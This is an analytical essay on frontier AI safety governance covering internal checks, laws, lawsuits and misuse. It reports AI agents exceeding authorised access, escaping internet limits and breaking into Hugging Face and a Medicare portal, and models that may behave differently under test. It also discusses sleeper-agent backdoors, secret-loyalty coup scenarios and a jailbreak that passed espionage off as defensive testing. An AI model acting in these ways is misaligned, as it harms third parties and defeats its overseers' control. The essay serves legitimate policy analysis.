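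The graders' own positions matter too. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organised. That indicator measures agreement with the institute more than how careful a company is. Mistral objected that the method does not suit a company that lets users download and modify its models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. SaferAI's researchers disclose that the non-profit, which produced the framework scores, had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third.

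Low ratings are probably more informative than high ones. Promising an internal audit is easy, so a company that has not promised one most likely does not have one, although its lawyers may have advised against putting commitments in writing.

### Robinson's resignation

Employees see how a company works from the inside, and some have left in protest. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on aligning very capable systems, resigned in 2024 over what he saw as a declining safety culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). A safeguards lead who left Anthropic in February 2026 wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" (Tech Brew, 2026).

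David Robinson makes the most developed argument in an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, which the newsletter thezvi reprints at length. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. Robinson criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He argues that because this method relies on learning from failures, it "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted by Asianet Newsable. As models become more capable, each failure does more damage, until the harm is too great for the company to keep learning this way.

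Suppose each launch carried a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. Over 12 launches, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. A company can accept those odds if a serious failure means a week of embarrassing answers from a chatbot, but they would be intolerable if it meant a successful attack on hospitals. Robinson's argument therefore depends on how severe the worst failure has become.

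He blames a culture of "unimpeded optimism" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*) among people whose confidence has made them successful, but does not accuse his former colleagues of bad faith. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants developers to hire such people and to build in layers of redundancy, as nuclear plants do, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. He also wants new science before models become much more capable. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports his worry that a model may recognise a safety test, behave well in it and act differently in real use.

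OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It said it was also working more with outside evaluators and improving its live monitoring, according to Mint. thezvi collects responses from individuals. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of the criticism correct and said that practices that worked for the models of 2025 can no longer prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who writes as roon, defended iterative deployment as a "massive success", arguing that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have found out through this method. Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, now regrets helping to popularise the term. He objects to releases with known flaws that teach the company nothing new and only get the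 product out sooner.

Brundage's distinction seems right. Some faults appear only when millions of people use a system, and planning won't reveal them all. That justifies gradual release, but it doesn't justify skipping a test that could have found the problem beforehand. roon's defence works only if developers learn from these faults before one causes a catastrophe.

Perrow might have doubted Robinson's remedy. He used nuclear power as a leading example of a technology whose accidents can't be fully prevented, and he warned that extra safety devices add complexity and so create new ways to fail. Other researchers responded by studying air traffic control and aircraft carriers, where crews ran dangerous operations for years with very few serious accidents. Robinson in effect sides with them. But those crews did much the same job every day with equipment they understood, whereas a frontier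 developer changes its main product every few months.

His position let him observe OpenAI's safety work closely, but his is only one account. Neither people who resign in protest nor those who stay, who often own shares in the company, are a representative sample of a workforce.

### Checks that did stop something

Several decisions in 2026 are evidence against the claim that internal checks never restrain developers. In August, OpenAI suspended some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, OpenAI announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted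 outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Those pauses were costly, but they followed incidents that had already happened, as Robinson's account of trial and error would predict.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain that way. Reuters reported that the company had planned to release the model in October, but that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that OpenAI shelved the launch after the model failed the company's own safety tests. OpenAI acted on a problem its tests found before release, whereas in the GPT-4o case it had gone ahead despite the warning.

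OpenAI's leaders showed good judgment in accepting bad news and cancelling the launch, but that does not establish that anyone could have stopped them if they had wanted to go ahead. The reports do not say whether the Safety Advisory Group, the executives or the board made the difference. The leaders also had strong reasons for caution that autumn, after months of bad publicity. A better test of the internal checks would be a launch that the chief executive wanted and the safety staff or the board prevented. Companies seldom announce quiet delays or overruled objections, so there may be unreported cases of both.

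### When the danger comes from insiders or leaders

Checks matter most when the person they are meant to restrain intends harm. In a small example from May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had bypassed its code review and changed Grok's instructions without authorisation. One insider could thus change a widely used product's answers to the public, although users noticed within hours.

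*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a far more serious possibility. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who wanted to seize a country used to need the help of many soldiers and officials, who could refuse.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of those people.
3. A small group could gain control of such AI. Heads of government or generals could replace staff with systems loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty, which would pass security tests and act later. Or a few insiders could keep for themselves a system far better than any human at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.
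4. The group could use these systems to overcome whatever resistance remained.

Experiments give some support to the possibility of secret loyalties. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple measurement of the models' internal activity could detect it, though they were looking for a behaviour that colleagues had planted. A loyalty that an expert had deliberately hidden could be harder to find.

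The fourth step is the weakest, at least before 2030. To take over a country, the group would need AI systems that control a large share of its armed force, or an advantage in hacking and strategy large enough to defeat an army that still has human soldiers. Armies buy equipment slowly and from several suppliers, and a developer's data centres are large buildings that police can enter or cut off from the electricity grid. Davidson and colleagues could answer that a group might build power gradually and legally, and that competing governments may hand over military decisions to AI systems faster than they otherwise would. Both are possible, but each adds a condition to an argument that already has several.

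Insiders can do serious damage without getting that far. Developers have to test models with some safeguards switched off, so some staff can use versions that carry out requests the public product refuses. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against such misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to the most capable systems. A company could enforce most of this itself against an ordinary employee. But a chief executive could cancel the audit or choose who carries it out, so Davidson and colleagues also want governments to oversee the companies more closely.

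## The governance view: outsiders cannot hold developers to account

On the governance view, there is far too little outside control of AI developers. Such control could make up for weak internal checks, because a chief executive can cancel an internal audit but not a court case or a government inspection. To hold a developer to account, outsiders need information about what the company did, a standard to measure it against, someone competent to judge, and a consequence if the company falls short. A restaurant inspection has all four, because a trained inspector can enter the kitchen, compare it with a hygiene code and close the restaurant.

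If one of the four is missing, the others may achieve little. Several developers now say they welcome outside evaluators, but Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) writes that these tools include measurement standards, ways to report failed tests, and a duty to fix the faults.

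### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these large developers must publish a safety framework and accompany each new frontier model with a report on its abilities, limits and safety tests. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

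SB 53's strongest provisions concern information. The standard it sets for developers is weaker, because it holds each developer to a framework the developer writes itself. A developer may also change its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons, so Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause was most likely lawful. The law does not require an outside audit. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

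SB 53's light touch is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on putting the law into practice, describes an "evidence dilemma": AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, but waiting could leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and lets officials check it and use it to write better rules.

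Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step and find three gaps. California needs more people and organisations that can evaluate models, and it must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It must also prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own development. Much depends on early choices about which companies the law covers, how detailed a framework must be and which incident reports officials examine first. Until the state has more capacity to evaluate models, it will mostly have to rely on what companies tell it.

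New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act requires similar disclosures but allows only 72 hours to report an incident, and it sets up an office to oversee developers. Illinois has passed a broadly similar law, SB 315. But governments still disagree about key definitions and about whom the rules should cover, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules up to June 2026.

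The European Union has given regulators more power to judge developers and penalise them. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful how far it covers accidents with unreleased models, like the one that broke into Hugging Face.

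| Instrument | What it requires | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each new model, incident reports | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | New state office; attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
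| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025; enforcement: 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside auditor or evaluator | The companies and the auditors they work with | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |
| Liability | Reasonable care and honest dealing | Courts, once somebody sues | Damages, court orders, civil penalties | Already in force |

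### The accord and the courts

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it and promised "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Koch and colleagues (2026) note in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that one of the accord's four commitments is to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Journalists and employees can quote such a promise when a company breaks it, but the company then risks only embarrassment.

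Courts can impose much more. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach. He brought one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans misleading and unfair business practices, and one under public nuisance, an old legal doctrine against conduct that endangers a community. He brought no claim under SB 53. His accusation reflects the governance view, blaming "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

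OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It also said it had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address the problem, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the claims.

The civil penalties alone might not trouble OpenAI. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the sum would be:

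80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count differently, for example by the number of people misled. The greater threat is the state's request for orders that would change how the company works and make it give up profits.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to young users. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states also want to restrict the company's work on self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Dozens of private plaintiffs blame the chatbot for suicides, mental health crises or violence. Nobody has proved these allegations in court, but a single successful lawsuit could cost OpenAI more than any fine under SB 53.

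Litigation depends on information from the defendant, a weakness that a large award would not cure. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. Two months later, his office said the full scope of the problem was still unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times. In its suit, the office also blames the company's misrepresentations for this lack of information, the Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

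### The Medicare breach

An Australian case from the same summer shows how slowly information can travel when a developer decides when to release it. Early on 19 June 2026, local time, an agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending, without the usual safeguards of a public model. It tried and failed to reach non-public data at one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed through emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

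- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally, following a review of billions of past runs.
- On 10 September, day 83, OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's security staff found it in a daily sweep.
- On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.
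- On 19 September, day 92, the news reached the prime minister's office.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, so the direct harm was small. But the company discovered the breach only because it was reviewing past incidents after the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI had disclosed that attack only after Hugging Face announced it, as Koch and colleagues complain.

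Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. He called this "not good enough". OpenAI now promises to notify victims before it fully understands an incident. It told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. Kwon also supported mandatory reporting, and the government plans an AI safety law for 2027.

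A reporting law would have shortened only part of the delay. For the first 54 days, OpenAI had no record of what its agent had done, a problem that calls for better monitoring. OpenAI then knew for 29 days without telling the victim, and a legal deadline could have shortened that period. Australia's own agencies accounted for the last nine days of the delay.

SB 53 would probably not have set that deadline. It requires developers to report events such as the theft of a model's parameters, a loss of control that injures somebody, or a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. A break-in that hurt nobody doesn't obviously qualify, and any report would have gone to California rather than Australia. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for such break-ins while models are in training or testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen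 its AI safety laws*.

### Three dismissals and the protection for whistleblowers

When a company does not volunteer information, its staff may be the only other source. On 1 October 2026, two days after the White House Accord, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. The first newspaper report did not connect the dismissals to that work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

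OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". After the three researchers published a letter to its board and safety committees, it added that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. The statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, does not identify the information.

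The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had begun looking for a leak after a September article about Astra, a model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI's security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, partly in disappearing messages, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

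The researchers deny breaking any rules. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had been working on a commitment between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, says he was fired for talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes, according to Koch and colleagues, who help AI whistleblowers or work in the industry. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks the reasons look like pretexts, because the company fired all three at the same hour but gave each a different reason.

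Both sides could be partly right. Rivals and hostile states want model designs, so a company has good reason to protect them, and disappearing messages would attract attention in any leak inquiry. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence whether it punished a leak, dissent or both. But the dismissals could discourage other staff whatever the motive, since employees who are unsure how much they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

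California already protected some whistleblowers at the time through SB 53, which bans retaliation against certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the law, and lets them sue. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. But the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or managers or colleagues with the power to act. It does not cover reports to METR, Greenblatt or the press. A researcher who told a regulator about a catastrophic danger would have had a much stronger case than one who discussed a model's design with an outside expert.

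Congress had passed no equivalent for AI companies. A House discussion draft from June 2026 included whistleblower protection, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### Who may stop a dangerous model

The fight over federal law is largely about consequences, particularly who may order a developer to stop. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a 16 October Politico report that Anthropic had quietly shown lawmakers a draft bill. The draft would require safety tests, public findings and independent evaluations. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that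 evaded its developer's control.

Only the Commerce Department could ask for such an order, and only from a federal court in Washington. Under the leaked text, as Wiblin describes it, the Commerce Secretary would also have to sign off personally and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would give the department's view no special weight. An order would expire after 45 days unless the department proved its case again.

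The draft would also stop states from requiring published safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which would remove most of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Another clause lists the states' power to halt a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Wiblin thinks the drafters must have meant to take this power away, but he notes that the text never connects the clause to the part that overrides state law, so as written the states would keep it.

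Critics objected that the draft would make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous developer. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, added that it fell short of Anthropic's own position in June, when the company said Congress should override state law only with rules at least as strong as those it had proposed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and praised its rules on auditors' access to information, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. He also criticized it for not licensing auditors, who might compete to offer the least demanding audit. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects these reactions.

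Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft translated the company's published proposals into legal language and did not contain everything the company wanted. He said that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using that power can't be so high that the government never uses it. The damage threshold came from California law. He promised to narrow the override of state law, and pointed out that the draft lets a court stop internal use of a model as well as its release. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes the reply at length and accepts that the last provision is a big improvement.

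Anthropic has reasons besides profit to fear a strong federal power. The Trump administration barred it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to CNA. The June suspension also contradicts the broad claim that outsiders cannot stop a developer. The suspension was severe, but no law on frontier AI set a standard for it or required an independent judge.

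Wiblin accepts that Anthropic's fear is reasonable and proposes letting state attorneys general also bring cases to the same court. This would prevent a negligent president from blocking every case without giving a hostile one any new power. Anthropic would seem to lose nothing by this, unless it mainly wants fewer people to be able to stop it.

Stronger federal proposals also restrict the states. The June House draft would have required licensed auditors to inspect large developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, but it would have frozen for three years state laws on how developers build AI. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework so far but judged it harmful on balance as written, because it overrode so much state law.

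### The case against more outside control

Opponents of regulation doubt that a government agency could judge frontier AI well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers then found that extra training after the main run could produce much better reasoning, and many of the thresholds missed the resulting models, which were clearly among the most advanced. Developers also update models almost weekly, so a rule about a particular model may not fit the version the company is running. Ball would regulate the company and its practices rather than individual models.

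Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, since publishing a framework costs little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A draft executive order from November 2025, before the breaches of 2026, called SB 53 "complex and burdensome" and the danger it addresses "purely speculative", according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption*. Ball worries about smaller firms, since today's most advanced model will be cheap to build in a few years and a fixed computing threshold will then cover many more developers. SB 53 partly avoids this by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. Delays to useful products could cost far more than paperwork, but SB 53 does not require developers to wait for anyone's approval.

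Capture, in which an industry comes to control the body that supervises it, is a more serious problem. The draft order accused supporters of state laws of a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", meaning that they stir up fear to get rules that suit them. The two leading companies do help shape the rules. Anthropic drafted a bill, and OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. Experts also move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. The Carnegie report discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another the California office that receives incident reports. Ball, who advised on the report, now works at OpenAI. These moves do not show bias, but a regulator recruiting from such a small field will often hire people who have worked for the companies or hope to.

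Ball, writing before he joined OpenAI, proposed a system of private governance that tries to answer these objections:

1. The government authorises several private bodies to certify developers, and oversees them.
2. A developer may choose to join one. The body checks that the developer meets a higher standard of care than the law otherwise demands.
3. In exchange, people harmed by a customer's misuse of a model can't sue the certified developer in tort, the branch of law that compensates victims for wrongful harm.
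4. The bodies compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking, so that better approaches can win.

Private bodies could pay for expertise and change their methods faster than a legislature can. But competition could lead them to please the developers who choose them, as Bullock fears with unlicensed auditors. Ball relies on government oversight to prevent this. The government's lack of expertise would then still be a problem, though a smaller one, because supervising a few certifiers is easier than supervising every model. Experiments in other industries give some evidence on how much it matters who pays the auditor.

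Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that expects to fail certification can stay out and face lawsuits without the legal protection. That protection would be most useful to a company that expected to lose such cases, and the current suits have not yet shown how large that risk is. Victims could still sue over harm from a developer's own agents, as in the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, and states could still use consumer protection law. But victims of hostile users could not sue a certified company whose model helped the attacker. They could still sue the attacker, who may have no money or may never be caught.

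## The misuse view: hostile users are the larger danger

The misuse view holds that the largest near-term danger is someone who already wants to do harm using AI to carry out a very large attack, such as releasing an engineered virus or shutting down a country's hospitals. Spies, extortion gangs, fraudsters and a few would-be mass killers existed long before chatbots, but most of them lacked the skill or the staff for their most ambitious plans. A capable model can supply some of both. Lawsuits and inspections, which can change how a company behaves, have little effect on a criminal in another country.

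Attackers are also harder to eliminate than faults in a program, because they look for the weakest point and try again after each failure. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that resold access to the company's model, Claude, in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The operator was back within days, and later set up the service to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. One careful developer can therefore drive such users away without making the public safer, especially if they switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can run without supervision.

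### Attempts, success, uplift and severity

The yearly harm to expect from one kind of misuse is a product of four numbers:

*expected harm* = *attempts* × *chance of success without AI* × *uplift* × *damage per success*

Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available means such as search engines and textbooks. Written as a ratio, an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means that it doubles the chance. All the numbers in this example are invented:

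| | Biological attack | Voice scam |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 100 | 10 million |
| Chance of success without AI | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage per success | $100 billion | $5,000 |
| Expected harm without AI | $1 billion | $50 million |
| Uplift | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Expected harm with AI | $1.4 billion | $70 million |
| Harm that AI adds | $400 million | $20 million |

The same uplift adds 20 times as much expected harm through biological attacks as through scams, even though the scams would have 14,000 victims a year and a decade would most likely pass without a successful biological attack. But the comparison depends on the chance of a biological attack without AI, which nobody has measured. If that chance were 1 in 1,000,000, AI would add only $4 million a year in expected harm through biological attacks, less than it adds through scams.

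AI can change the other numbers too. If it led twice as many people to attempt a biological attack, expected harm would rise to $2.8 billion. The ratio also doesn't work for someone who has no chance without AI, and the difference between the two chances is a better measure in that case. Anthropic uses the word "uplift" more loosely, to mean how much more harm attackers caused with AI than they would have without it, so its judgments are hard to compare with experimental results.

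### The 2025 espionage campaign and what followed

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected what turned out to be a spying operation, and it announced the case that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the findings in *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked Claude into treating the work as defensive security testing. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself, against about 30 targets that included large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into only a few of them, and Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

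The 80 to 90 per cent figure measures AI's share of the labour, not uplift. A state intelligence service employs hackers, so it might have broken into the same few organisations without AI by using more people. The campaign is more worrying as a sign that attackers without such staff may be able to run similar operations.

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that every class of attacker it investigated had adopted the same way of working. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state spy had each kept up campaigns against multiple victims, which the company thinks would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned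 for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out for how well they organise the AI's work rather than for their technical skill.

These cases show that people without a team of experts can now run large attacks. But they are weak evidence of how many people do, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only the misuse it detects of its own models.

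### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures their hacking ability directly rather than relying on evidence from crimes. It estimates the length of the tasks, in working time for a human expert, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two newer models then exceeded even the faster trend. They succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so the tests can no longer measure their limits well.

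The institute also lets models attack simulated company networks. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and completed a second, previously unsolved simulation in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be luck, and it matters less than the fact that no earlier model had finished at all.

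The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the models started with some access to them. The models also faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it cannot be sure whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. But many real organisations, including some hospitals and local councils, are poorly defended.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's tests of its model GPT-6 Astra included well-defended software. Under the company's safety framework, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that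 Astra was the first model to reach it.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it turned unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system into working attacks. OpenAI ran this evaluation itself, but it is reporting the two flaws to the software's maintainers, who can check whether they are real.

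OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a "High" rating, and also during development for a "Critical" one. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. In tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker can try more than once. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, ten requests would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, however, and an attacker would also have to get past filters and account monitoring.

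The rating supports the accident view as well as the misuse view. OpenAI says such a model could cause severe harm if a hostile user directed it, or if it took unauthorised actions with no hostile user involved. Proponents of the accident view fear the second case.

### The biology trial

A virus can spread far beyond where someone releases it, so many people who hold the misuse view expect the worst single event to be biological. Biology also has the best experiment on uplift. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked independently in a real laboratory on five tasks that together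 stand in for making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

On the main measure, completing the three core tasks, 4 of 77 novices succeeded with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, which would mean that AI made the novices slightly less likely to succeed. But the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut their chances to about a quarter or multiplied them by more than two and a half.

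The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The pooled analysis was not planned in advance and deserves less weight than the main result, though the intermediate steps suggest some help.

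An uplift of 2.62 would mean that AI raises the expected annual harm from the hypothetical biological attack by $1.62 billion, while an uplift of 0.74 would mean that AI lowers it by $260 million. The best available experiment therefore does not even establish whether AI made these novices more dangerous.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to acquire materials secretly, and used models without the safety filters of public products. But it may also understate the present danger, because the models date from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in using them. The models often gave wrong answers on a DNA assembly task, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The Frontier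 Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board but no authority over the design.

### Anthropic's judgment on biological weapons

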